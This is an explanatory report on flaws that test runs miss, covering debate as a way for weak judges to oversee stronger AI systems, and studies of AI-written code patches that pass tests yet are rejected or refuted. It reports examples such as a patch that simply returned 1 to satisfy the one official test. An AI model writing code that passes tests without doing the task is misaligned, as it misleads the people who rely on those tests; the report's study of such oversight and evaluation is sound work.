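# Serious flaws in software and plans that no test run reveals

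## What a failing test proves, and four kinds of flaw it misses

Testing software means running it on chosen inputs and checking whether it does the right thing. When a test fails, anyone with a copy of the program can repeat the run and see it fail again. This makes a failing test about the strongest evidence a critic can bring against a program.

Some serious flaws never cause a test to fail. A program can pass all its tests and still be so tangled that nobody can change it safely, or it can correctly carry out an unlawful rule. Its code may contain a security hole that no attacker has yet found how to trigger. A plan can succeed in every rehearsal because the rehearsals left out what a determined opponent would do. Anyone judging such work must rely on non-executable evidence, which includes expert reading, measurements of structure, the history of past changes, legal analysis and mathematical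 argument. This evidence is hard to weigh, especially for a judge who knows less than the people arguing. Research on the oversight of AI systems studies judges in that position.

### Debate and the executable counterexample

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a way for a person to supervise AI systems that know more than the person does. Two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to look for flaws in the other's case. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting.

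Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem needs, to estimate how far a weak judge could get. Suppose the judge can only carry out quick checks, written H, whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the question q. Alone, the judge can answer questions in the class P. If an AI system may supply a witness x, a piece of evidence that H can check, the judge can settle every question of the form ∃x. H(q, x), which is the class NP. If an opponent may then reply with y, the form becomes ∃x ∀y. H(q, x, y). With polynomially many turns and perfect play on both sides, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. They offer these results only as analogies, since real judges and models are much messier than H.

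One of their examples shows how a debate reduces a claim to one the judge can check. Alice states how many prime numbers lie below some enormous number. The judge cannot count them. But if Alice's total is false, her count for the lower half of the range or her count for the upper half must be false, and Bob says which. Alice must then give a count for each half of that half. They go on until they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether that number is prime.

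An executable counterexample is an input or scenario that anyone can run to make the software or plan visibly fail. In the terms above, it is a witness, and it needs one move. Other criticisms need argument and counter-argument to reach a point small enough for the judge to check. A failing run starts at such a point, and the judge can check it without believing the critic or understanding the code.

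Debate depends on material that neither side can falsify. Irving and colleagues showed this in a small experiment in which two programs argued about which handwritten digit a picture contained. The judge, also a program, saw only the pixels they revealed. They could choose misleading pixels but could not misreport them. Given six random pixels, the judge named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the six, accuracy rose to 88.9%. A picture counted as a success only if the honest player won whichever of the nine wrong digits the liar claimed.

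Researchers measure what the opponent contributes by comparing debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an answer and nobody replies. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, ran both with people playing the experts. Their judges answered questions about a story that only the experts had read, and the lone consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges chose correctly in 84% of the debates and 74% of the consultancies, although the difference disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human experts. The judges could check the arguments only against short verbatim quotations from the story. A genuine quotation can still mislead, because other passages may outweigh it. But one real failing run disproves the claim that a program always computes the right fee, however many other runs succeed. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026),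 in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, accordingly count a counterexample input among the concrete grounds a critic can give for rejecting code.

### The parts of a failing test

From here on, the example is an invented program that computes late fees for a public library. A loan lasts 21 days, and the specification (the statement of what the program should do) sets a fee of 20 cents for each day after the due date. A critic reports that the program charges 80 cents for a book due on 1 March and returned on 4 March, when it should charge 60.

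The critic's report has four parts. The program is one particular version of the code. The input is the pair of dates. The environment is everything else that can affect the run, such as the settings, the contents of the loans database, the computer's clock, and the people and other systems the program deals with. The test oracle is whatever decides whether the result is right, which in this test is an expected value, 60 cents, but in others may be a specification, a crash detector or a person.

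*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines these notions formally. Stimuli include explicit inputs, configuration, database contents and device states. Observations include output, running time, power consumption and even heat. A test oracle is a partial function that takes a sequence of stimuli and observations and returns true if the behaviour is acceptable, false if it is not, and nothing if it does not cover that sequence. The survey also defines a "ground truth" oracle, which always gives the right answer, and notes that nobody can know it in all but the most trivial cases.

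A judge who repeats the critic's run no longer has to trust the critic's honesty, but still relies on the four parts. If the library uses a newer version of the program, or the board has quietly changed the fee to 80 cents for the first three days, the run proves nothing about the fees borrowers actually pay.

### Presence and absence

A failing test proves much more than a passing one. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra explained why in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), using the example of a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There are 2^54 possible multiplications, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit will perform only a negligible fraction of them in its working life, but nobody knows in advance which, so its users need all of them to be right. Dijkstra concluded that testing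 can show "the presence of bugs" but never their absence, a sentence programmers have quoted ever since.

The sentence has exceptions. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that if a function accepts only a finite set of inputs, trying every one of them proves it correct. As with the multiplier, though, a finite set can quickly become too large to test in full. Dijkstra also limited his argument to mechanisms treated as black boxes. His remedy was to look inside and to build programs whose structure makes a proof possible. He thought large programs made this urgent, because a small chance of error in each component adds up to a large one in the whole. If each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole is correct with probability of roughly p^N, so a thousand components at 99.9% each give only about 37%.

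All of this concerns inputs that nobody has tried. Suppose that a tester had the 10,000 years and ran the program on every input there is. Some flaws would still escape, because the input is only one of the four parts of a test, and a flaw can hide behind each of the others as well:

- The program: a sound version and a flawed version behave alike on every run, so the flaw lies in the text.
- The test oracle: the run produces the bad result, and the oracle accepts it.
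- The input: some input triggers the failure, and nobody has tried it.
- The environment: the simulated world lacks the opponent who would cause the failure.

This is a working classification for comparing the cases in this report, and it does not come from the testing literature. A flaw's category depends on which part would have to change before a test failed. Some flaws fit more than one category, and people arguing about a flaw often disagree about which one it belongs in.

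### Flaws in the text

Theorists have worked out fairly precisely which claims about a program a run can refute. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. A safety property forbids some "bad thing". If an execution σ violates a safety property P, the violation is irremediable after some finite number of states i, meaning that every execution that begins with the same i states also violates P. One finite run is therefore enough to refute the claim that a program satisfies P. For example, "the program never charges a negative fee" is a safety property, and a single run that charges a negative fee refutes it.

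A liveness property instead requires that some "good thing" eventually happens, as in "every disputed fee eventually gets a decision". However long a borrower has waited, the decision may still come tomorrow, so no partial run refutes the claim. Adding a 30-day deadline makes it a safety property, because if there is no decision by day 31, the violation is final. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property in their sense is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For instance, a fully correct program never stops with a wrong answer, which is safety, and eventually stops, which is liveness.

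Some requirements also can't be violated by any single run. Suppose the slip that the library prints at its public desk must not reveal which books a borrower had. One slip can't show whether the system meets this requirement, but two runs with the same dates and different titles refute it if they print different slips. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) develops the theory of such requirements. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of executions, so a system satisfies or violates it through all its runs taken together. The paper calls a requirement k-safety if at most k finite runs are enough to refute it, and proves that any such requirement is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of k copies of the system running side by side. The critic can therefore still give the judge inputs to run, two in the library example and at most k for any k-safety requirement.

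For some requirements, no finite set of observations can prove a violation. One example is a limit on the mean response time over all runs, because enough quick responses in other runs could always bring the mean down. The same is true of a family of confidentiality rules which require that, for certain runs, certain other runs also be possible, because a run that seems to be missing may just not have been observed yet.

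Maintainability, the ease and safety with which people can understand and change software later, lies outside this scheme. Suppose the library's programmers correctly copied the fee rule into six places: the desk screen, the self-service machine, the website, the reminder letters, the monthly accounts and the annual report. A tidier version would contain the rule once and refer to it six times. Both versions give the same output for every input in every environment. Clarkson and Schneider model a system as the set of its executions, so two versions with the same set satisfy the same hyperproperties. No number of runs of the present program can show whether it contains six copies of the rule or one. The two versions might differ slightly in speed, but that would have no bearing on the flaw.

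The trouble starts when the board raises the fee to 25 cents. A programmer has to find all six copies, and one who overlooks the reminder letters will send borrowers the wrong amount. A test may well fail at that point, but the failure is in a later program, and it depends on who made the change and how carefully. In 1970, Dijkstra named a program's "adaptability or manageability" as a concern separate from its correctness.

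The critic can show a judge that the six copies exist by putting them side by side. It is harder to decide how much they matter, because that depends on how often the fee will change and how good the future programmers will be. A defender can reasonably reply that the board has not changed the fee in fifteen years.

### Flaws that the test oracle accepts

Suppose a library is closed from 24 December to 2 January, and a borrower returns a book due on 23 December when it reopens on 3 January. The specification sets a fee of 20 cents for each day after the due date, so the program charges $2.20 for eleven days. The test expects $2.20, and it passes. But the library's bylaws forbid charging for the ten days it was closed, when the borrower could not have returned the book, so the correct fee is 20 cents.

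Here the flaw is visible in the run, but the oracle accepts it. Barr and colleagues call an oracle D sound if everything it accepts is correct, so that D(a) implies G(a), where a is the test and G is the ground truth. They call it complete if it accepts everything that is correct, so that G(a) implies D(a). The library's oracle is unsound for every loan that runs into a closure, and more tests from the same specification will only produce more passes.

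The oracle problem is the difficulty of telling a system's correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour for a given input. Programmers have made far more progress in automating the generation of inputs than the checking of outputs. Barr and colleagues collected 694 publications on test oracles from 1978 to 2012. The largest group, 317, dealt with oracles taken from formal specifications, which most working testers do not have. Another 76 dealt with implicit oracles, which need no specification because they look for obvious faults such as crashes. A crash detector would not flag the Christmas fee. Testers have even less to go on when a program was written to find an answer that nobody knew.

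A mismatch between program and specification does not show which of them is wrong. Barr and colleagues describe an early system that compared a program's operations with a set of equations. When the two disagreed, the fault could lie "in the implementation or in the axiom", and when they agreed, the tester gained some assurance about both. The Christmas fee shows how weak that assurance can be when the program copies the error. The survey also describes the pseudo-oracle, a second version of the program written by an independent team, whose results the tester compares with those of the first. This catches programming mistakes, but two teams that start from the same faulty fee rule will both arrive at $2.20, so the comparison will not reveal the error.

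When no automatic oracle can decide whether an output is correct, a person has to, and that person may know about informal expectations and norms that nobody wrote down. The essay *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* treats oracles as heuristic devices, useful tools that sometimes point to the wrong decision. A critic can therefore prove that the program charges $2.20 by running it, but to show that $2.20 is wrong, the critic has to cite the bylaws, and the judge has to read them. If the judge accepts the critic's reading, the old run becomes an executable counterexample without any change to the program or the input.

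### Flaws that wait for an input

The late-fee program does not check the return date. If a clerk types 1926 instead of 2026, the program calculates that the book is about a hundred years early, multiplies a large negative number of days by 20 cents, and credits the borrower with roughly $7,300. This violates the safety property about negative fees. A single run with such a date would reveal the violation, but the program's tests have never included one.

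Whether more testing would have found the flaw depends partly on how many combinations of dates there are to try. A century has about 36,500 days, so there are about 1.3 billion pairs of due date and return date. At a thousand runs a second, a machine could try them all in a little over fifteen days. If the fee also depended on a third date, such as the day the borrower joined the library, trying every combination would take more than 1,500 years. Testers therefore choose samples, and a tester who has never thought of a mistyped century will probably not include one.

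A critic who reads the code may notice the missing check before anyone has an input that exploits it. The evidence is non-executable at that stage, but further work can turn it into a failing test. The judge may therefore fairly ask the critic for a date that breaks the program. It would be a mistake to ask for such an input in the case of the six copies of the fee rule, because none exists. The request can also go wrong here, since finding the input may take years of skilled work, and the critic's failure to produce one quickly is weak evidence that there is none.

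### Flaws that need an opponent

The library charges late fees so that borrowers return books and other people can read them. One borrower wants to keep a popular novel for a year, so every 21 days she returns it and immediately borrows it again, which resets the due date. After 17 visits she has had the book all year and owes nothing. The program has computed every fee correctly, but the people waiting for the novel never got to read it.

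Before using the program, the library tested it on simulated borrowers who returned their books early or late at random and had no goals. The simulation therefore assumed that there were no opponents. This was its adversary model, the set of assumptions about what an opponent knows, wants and can do. Adding more random borrowers would not have helped much, because a random borrower would be very unlikely to keep up the trick for a year.

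She chose her sequence of visits after studying the rule, and she can choose another if the rule changes. This distinguishes it from the mistyped date, although one could call both inputs that nobody had tried. If the library forbids borrowing a book on the day of its return, she and a friend can take turns with their two cards. The library's claim for its rule has the same form as the two-turn debate described earlier: there is a rule x such that for every strategy y the books keep circulating. A simulation checks the rule only against the strategies that its authors included or enabled it to discover.

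A critic can still try to expose the flaw in a test run by adding the scheming borrower to the simulation. The run will then fail, but the planners will probably reply that the critic rigged the simulation and that no real borrower would go to such lengths for a novel. The judge then has to decide how real borrowers behave, because repeating the run won't settle that question.

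## Maintainers who rejected patches that had passed the tests

Maintainers of open-source software routinely judge flaws like the six copies of the fee rule in the invented library program. Outsiders propose changes as patches, and the maintainers, who are responsible for the code, decide which to merge. According to *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026), they ask whether a patch works and whether it fits the project's conventions, design and architecture.

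In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, estimated that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written patches that had passed their tests. The estimate allows for inconsistency among the maintainers who reviewed the patches.

### How METR ran the reviews

The patches came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems that users had reported in 12 open-source Python projects. An AI system receives a problem's description and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch. According to Epoch AI, another research organisation, an automated grader then runs two sets of tests on the patch. The first set failed because of the bug and should now pass, while the second passed before and should still pass. The benchmark also includes the human-written patch that the project merged for each problem.

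METR recruited four active maintainers, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation generator Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches that five AI models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5) had written for 95 of the problems. The grader had passed 265 of them. METR used the other 31 to check whether the grader was rejecting good patches, and found that it had done so for only one of the 27 problems involved. In its main analysis, METR therefore assumed that the maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests.

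The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally do. They accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave a reason if they refused it. METR mixed 47 of the human-written patches in with the AI-written ones and did not tell the maintainers which were which.

METR had good reason to hide whether a person or an AI had written each patch. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers how willing they would be to accept, without requesting more explanation, a change that had passed its automated checks. When the change was a refactor, which reorganises code without altering its behaviour, 146 respondents were less willing to accept the AI-written version than the human-written one, and 21 were more willing. METR's precaution may not have worked completely, because AI-written code often has a recognisable style and a maintainer might remember a patch that the project had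 merged.

### The adjustment for refused human work

The maintainers accepted only about 68% of the 47 human patches, although their own projects had merged all of them. METR uses this 68% as the baseline for good work judged by these reviewers, and divides each model's acceptance rate by it. A model with a 34% acceptance rate gets an adjusted score of 0.34 / 0.68 = 50%. METR doesn't adjust the grader's scores, because all the human patches pass the grader.

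Averaged over the five models, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the grader's pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. We can calculate the underlying averages from these two gaps. If the grader passed g per cent of all attempts and the maintainers accepted m per cent, then g − m = 34.9 and g − m/0.68 = 24.2, so g is about 58 and m is about 23, or 33 after adjustment. The maintainers therefore accepted about 39 of every 100 patches that passed the tests, or 58 after adjustment.

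Dividing by 68% gives the true share of good patches only if maintainers reject good AI-written patches as often as good human-written ones and never accept a bad patch. If they accept one bad patch in ten, the estimate falls from 58 good patches per 100 to about 51.

METR's margins of error leave out the uncertainty in the 68% figure, which is based on only 47 patches and could easily be 13 points too high or too low. At 55%, the adjusted gap would shrink to about 16 points, and at 81% it would grow to about 30. It is therefore fairly certain that a gap exists, but its exact size is unclear.

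METR is much less confident about the trend. The maintainers' adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the grader's pass rate (standard error 5.5). When METR kept only the models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1), and in scikit-learn alone the acceptance rate rose faster than the pass rate.

The gap in level appeared in all three projects, at 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Only one person reviewed the pytest patches, so the pytest figure may reflect the reviewer's strictness as much as the project's standards.

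### What one refusal is worth

If a judge who can't read code knows only that a maintainer refused a patch that passed its tests, METR's figures give a rough idea of how much weight to give the refusal. Of 100 such patches, 58 would be good and 42 bad. METR assumes that maintainers refuse all the bad ones. Based on their record with human work, they would also refuse 32% of the good ones, or about 19, so nearly a third of the 61 refusals would be mistakes.

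A second opinion would help if maintainers made their mistakes independently. Two maintainers would then both reject only about 6 of the 58 good patches, and when both rejected a patch, they would be right almost nine times in ten. But the study can't show whether their mistakes are independent, because the two scikit-learn maintainers reviewed different patches.

It may also be too harsh to call some of these refusals mistakes. The maintainers were reading old patches against old versions of the code, without continuous integration, the automated system that normally runs a project's tests and style checks on each new patch. The people who first merged the human patches did not work under these conditions.

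The maintainers also rated how close each patch was to being fit to merge. Human patches averaged about 90%, and about 85% of them scored 80% or more, so many of the refusals probably concerned finishing touches. When METR counted every patch above 80% as a success, the AI-written patches still did only about half as well as the grader's scores suggested, so the maintainers' fussiness over details does not explain the gap.

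METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each had one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their patches after review. METR thinks better instructions might remove many of the faults. The study also covered only one benchmark and one way of running the models, and newer models may do better. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reported a comment by Joel Becker, who co-wrote the study, that AI capabilities double every three to six months, so even a tenfold shortfall would close fast.

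### Refusals that a better test could have replaced

The maintainers chose among three main reasons for refusing a patch. "Core functionality" meant that the patch had bugs or did not properly solve the problem, and "breaks other code" meant that it damaged something else in the project. "Code quality" covered faults such as wordiness and disregard for the project's standards. The first two kinds of flaw should produce a failing run given the right input, so better tests could have caught them. Only the code-quality refusals concern flaws that no test run would reveal.

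According to The Decoder, METR attributed "a meaningful chunk" of the refusals to basic functional errors, so its "roughly half" figure should not be cited as the share of passing patches with flaws that no test can reveal.

The maintainers' reasons for rejecting passing patches varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more functional faults in its passing patches. With Claude 4 Opus, many attempts moved from failing the tests to failing only on code quality, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet mainly improved code quality. GPT-5 had 61 passing patches and Claude 4.5 Sonnet had 63, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker than Anthropic's models on code quality.

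The maintainers also based their functional objections on reading the patches, since they had no automated tests to run. METR asked them for a reason and written comments, but not for an input that made the patch fail. If METR had asked for one, they might have dropped some of these objections. Reviewers seem to prefer to judge by reading and reasoning. The 239 practitioners surveyed in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) put more weight on independent reasoning than on tests or explanations before approving AI-written changes.

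### The same function, written worse

METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and smaller study, tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. These tasks were harder than those in the later study. The human patches for them changed an average of more than 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the later study, and took their authors an average of 1.3 hours.

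The agent passed the human-written tests in 38% of its attempts. METR staff read 15 of its patches, four of which had passed, and judged that none could be merged as is. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor documentation, three broke formatting or typing rules, two had other quality problems, and one got the core functionality wrong. METR estimated that a passing patch needed another 26 minutes of human work on average, about a third of the time a person had taken to do the whole task.

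The study is useful mainly for its examples, because four patches are far too few to show how common such faults are. The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the patches, and they reviewed no human work for comparison.

One task was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a string, counting each emoji as one character even if the computer stores it as several. The agent's function passed all 26 tests, and METR called it and the human version "functionally identical". But the agent's version was longer, contained redundant checks on its arguments, and did its own counting although the library already had a function for that. As with the six copies of the fee rule, a critic can point to the repeated code but can't name an input that makes it fail.

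Formatting faults are easier to prove. A linter is a program that checks code against style rules without running it, and anyone who repeats the check will find the same violation. The judge can then be certain that the code breaks the rule, but still has to decide whether the rule matters.

### Turning an objection into a test

In *TESTJACK*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to find out how many passing solutions a critic could refute with a new test. Their system uses two AI agents. An auditing agent breaks the task description into separate requirements, then looks for requirements that the official tests do not check and for code in the solution that those tests never run. It writes a new test for each suspected fault. A reviewing agent then rereads the task description and throws out any test that requires something the description does not.

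A test t refutes a solution s only if it meets three conditions:

- t checks a requirement that the task description states or implies.
- The reference solution, usually the human patch that the project merged, passes t.
- s fails t.

Such a test, which Yao and colleagues call a witness, is an executable counterexample in the sense used here. The second condition is needed because an AI-written test may itself expect the wrong result (the oracle problem).

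An audit of 4,487 solutions that had passed the official tests of five benchmarks refuted 1,545 of them, or 34.4%. This lowered the share of attempts that counted as successful from 50.6% to 33.2%. One refuted solution was an AI-written patch that was supposed to make Navidrome, a music server, store the locations of album artwork in its database. The patch found the image files but never created the database column to hold their locations. It passed because the only official test checked that the program had found a file called cover.jpg. It failed the auditing agent's test, which checked for the column.

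Another patch was for Open Library, an online book catalogue. The program had to move readers' notes from one book record to another and count the notes it could not move because of a conflict. The official test contained only one conflict, and the patch simply returned 1. New tests with several conflicts, or with one conflict and one movable note, exposed the fault.

On SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that METR used, the audit refuted only 61 of 805 passing solutions, or 7.6%. The difference between this and METR's "roughly half" may overstate the share of patches with untestable flaws, because Yao and colleagues examined a newer model than METR did, GPT-5.6 Sol, which may make fewer functional mistakes, and their audit may have missed some faults. These two causes probably don't explain the whole difference, though, because the maintainers also considered code quality, which the audit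 ignored.

The audit had to ignore the emoji function. The audit's second and third conditions require the reference solution and the AI's solution to behave differently on some test. If the two behave alike, no test can meet these conditions, however badly one of them is written.

The audit can also miss a fault in behaviour. If the reference solution doesn't meet a requirement, it will fail any test of that requirement, and the auditing agent will discard that test even though it is fair.

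A third group of objections led to failing tests, but those tests did not settle whether the patches were wrong. One task was to write a scrolling text window with a flag to show whether it was "following the end" of the text. The description did not define the flag's value when automatic scrolling was off. The reference solution set it to false, while all 30 AI-written solutions set it to true and failed the new test, though both readings of the description make sense.

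Yao and colleagues use a rule of thumb for such cases. If the description never states a requirement and more than half of the models ignore it, the researchers blame the description and do not refute the solutions. They found at least one such requirement in 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, one of the five benchmarks. They admit that the rule may excuse solutions when most models skipped a requirement that was clear enough.

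A reduced version of the system audits only a sample of the solutions to each task, then runs any witness it finds against all the other solutions without reviewing the verdicts individually. On three of the benchmarks, this refuted 1,863 solutions with failing runs that anyone could have repeated, but the full audit agreed with only 49.2% of the refutations. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to unclear task descriptions.

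### Grading quality with a rubric

Tests have also become less useful for ranking the best models. By September 2026 the leading system passed 97% of SWE-bench Verified, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies on improving AI-written code. Researchers compare the quality of such code using structural metrics, linters, AI judges, rubrics and human reviewers. Kadam reviewed the literature alone, using language models for the first screening, and found weaknesses in all the automated measures.

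A comparison of 787,562 pairs of human and AI-written functions showed that complexity metrics added little information beyond code size. In another study, AI judges' readability scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.25 for Java code and 0.02 for Python. Systems that optimise a single measure also learn to exploit it, and Kadam mentions a case in which deleted code earned a perfect maintainability score. Kadam recommends using several measures, including at least one that the system did not optimise, and having people review a sample.

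A rubric divides a judgement of quality into separate criteria, which experts write in advance. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that the AI company Cognition built around rubrics. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects helped to write its 150 tasks, and spent more than 40 hours on each. Tests check whether a patch works, other programs check that it changes only the necessary files, and a language model assesses matters such as style and design. A patch that fails any criterion marked as a "blocker" scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted sum of the criteria it meets.

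To test the rubric, each task's author tries to get a passing score with a deliberately bad solution, then writes a good but unusual one to see whether the rubric wrongly rejects it. The author also writes four solutions of varying quality to check that their scores are in the right order.

A rubric applies the same standard to every patch, and the maintainers set that standard before they see the patch. This should reduce the kind of inconsistency METR found when it resubmitted human work, though two maintainers might still write different rubrics for the same task. Cognition claims that its benchmark misclassifies 81% fewer solutions than competing benchmarks, but the company made this measurement itself.

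One task shows that a rubric can catch flaws a test can't. The AI system had to create a function called LOG_WARNING and use it for every warning a program prints. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly to the error stream. The user sees the same text either way, so a test of the output passes. The maintainer had made correct use of the function a condition of acceptance, so the patch failed.

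Lu and colleagues defend the criterion by pointing to a possible later change. For example, if somebody changes LOG_WARNING to write to a file, the first line of each long warning will go to the file and the rest will still appear on the screen. A judge can easily confirm that the patch breaks the maintainer's rule. It is more debatable whether the fault deserves a score of zero, because it will do no harm if nobody ever changes the function.

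## Measuring maintainability by having someone else change the code

The LOG_WARNING fault will matter only if somebody changes the function later. Researchers can measure the effect of such a fault by taking two versions of a program that behave alike, setting the same follow-on task (a change that builds on existing code) for both, and comparing how long the work takes or how often it succeeds.

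Suppose 40 programmers have to raise the library's late fee to 25 cents. Half get the version with six copies of the fee rule, and half get the version with one. New tests check the fee on every screen, letter and report. If six of the 20 programmers with the copied rule miss a copy, and everyone in the other group gets the change right, the success rates differ by 30 percentage points, even though the two original programs behave identically in every run.

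The comparison is fair only if the two versions behave alike at the start. Otherwise a programmer may fail because of an existing bug rather than a tangled structure. The two groups of programmers must also be equally skilled. Researchers can assign people at random or, if the programmer is an AI system, use the same system on both versions.

The benchmarks that AI companies cite mostly measure task success rather than maintainability. Berndt, Ralph and colleagues (2026), in *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools*, examined the coding benchmarks in the published evaluations of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Seven of the eight whose measures they could analyse reported the share of tasks passed, and two of those added a rubric for quality. Berndt and colleagues would like benchmarks to show the long-term effects of AI coding tools on a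 codebase, but they warn that static metrics, which are computed from the program text, could not establish those effects by themselves.

### Four companies and one specification

Companies rarely pay for the same software twice, so it is hard to find two real programs that do the same job. In *Variability and Reproducibility in Software Engineering*, Anda, Sjøberg and Mockus (2009) studied four companies that each built the same system. The customer, a Norwegian research laboratory called Simula, wanted a website to keep track of its software-engineering studies. It invited 81 consultancies to bid, received 35 offers, and hired four whose prices differed widely.

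Each firm supplied two developers and a project manager, and all four teams worked in Java from the same 11-page specification. Simula tested the four systems thoroughly, so Anda and colleagues expected only minor differences in what the systems did. But the code differed substantially in length, in the number of classes (the units into which Java code is divided) and in how much work each class did.

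Anda and colleagues considered three ways to compare the systems' maintainability. One was to define a set of representative changes, make them in every system and record the effort, but they knew of no study that had evaluated maintainability this way. They used the other two, static metrics and expert assessment.

The metrics included the number of methods (small procedures) in each class, the number of calls between unrelated classes, and how closely related the methods within each class were. On these measures, System D looked good, A and B fair, and C poor. But System B was so large that it might be harder to maintain than its class averages suggested, and C's size might make it easier.

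The first expert, who had 25 years of experience, spent 60 hours on the code and scored each system on 11 characteristics. The second spent 16 hours and gave each system an overall score. They did not communicate, but they came to similar conclusions. Both rated A and D as good, and A came out best.

The experts and the metrics therefore agreed about D but not about A. The experts also agreed with each other, which suggests that they were responding to something real in the code, although two people with similar training may also share prejudices. Both methods predict how much effort future changes will take. To find out whether A was easier to change than D, somebody would have to change them both.

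### Developers who inherited AI-assisted code

In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of comparison with 151 volunteers, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, volunteers added a feature to a Java web application and produced 76 working solutions, 39 with an AI assistant and 37 without. In the second phase, 75 other volunteers each extended one of these solutions without AI help. The researchers randomly assigned each of them code written with or without the assistant.

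The developers who inherited AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, and the others took 173. Completion times varied so much that this 37-minute difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.56). The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower for the developers with AI-assisted code. Borg and colleagues also report an effect size, Cliff's delta, of −0.079, which means that a randomly chosen developer with AI-assisted code would finish before a randomly chosen developer from the other group only about 54% of the time.

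The trial was too small to rule out a moderate difference. Borg and colleagues had calculated that they needed 128 people in the second phase to have an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. With 75 people, the chance was 57% for a medium-sized effect and 17% for a small one.

The trial also could not clearly detect a difference between code written by beginners and code written by advanced Java programmers. The researchers estimated that the second developer would work 28% faster if the first had been an advanced Java programmer rather than a beginner, but the interval ran from 58% faster to 13% slower. The trial's failure to detect a difference between AI-assisted and unassisted code is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

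The timings were also rough. Nearly half of the 151 participants did not finish in one sitting, and the researchers replaced many of the recorded times with the participants' own estimates. Only a third of the people assigned to the second phase submitted a working solution. If bad code made some of them give up, their difficulties do not appear in the completion times.

Borg and colleagues had volunteers who already liked working with AI assistants write the original code with AI, instead of assigning participants at random. This group included more Java beginners than the group that worked without AI. The analysis adjusts for self-reported skill, but the groups may still differ in other ways.

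The study also measured quality with CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that falls when a file contains "code smells", patterns that programmers associate with code that is hard to understand or extend. It found no significant difference in this score either. Borg works for CodeScene, which sells the metric, and most of the evidence that it predicts maintenance costs and defects comes from earlier work by Borg and colleagues.

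One solution from the first phase shows a weakness of such scores. A Java beginner who pushed the AI assistant as far as possible added 10,788 lines, while nobody working without AI added more than 660. About 90% of the beginner's lines were comments, tests and a large styling library. The solution had the second-highest CodeHealth score of the phase, because the score is an average over files and does not reflect how many lines a successor will have to deal with.

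The volunteers did this work in late 2024, mostly with tools that completed code or answered questions in a chat window. None of them gave the whole task to an autonomous agent, so we can learn little from the trial about code that an agent wrote by itself.

### Agents that inherited agent-written code

AI agents make it much cheaper to repeat a follow-on task hundreds of times. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, built a framework called CodeThread that turns a problem from an existing benchmark into two tasks:

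1. The researchers delete the bodies of certain functions in the original human-written code, keeping their names and parameters.
2. A language model describes what the missing code should do, and an agent writes it again.
3. The researchers keep the agent's version only if it passes the tests that the original passed and still fails the tests for the benchmark's problem.
4. The same agent then tries to solve the benchmark's problem twice, starting once from the human code and once from the agent code.

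Four benchmarks supplied 1,377 suitable problems in ten programming languages. Some of the models' code did not pass the third step, so the main comparison covers the 406 problems on which all four models produced a usable version. The table shows how many percentage points the success rate rose or fell when an agent built on code written by an agent instead of a human. The task counts can be calculated from the published percentages.

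| Benchmark | Tasks | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 99 | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 32 | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 259 | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | 16 | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

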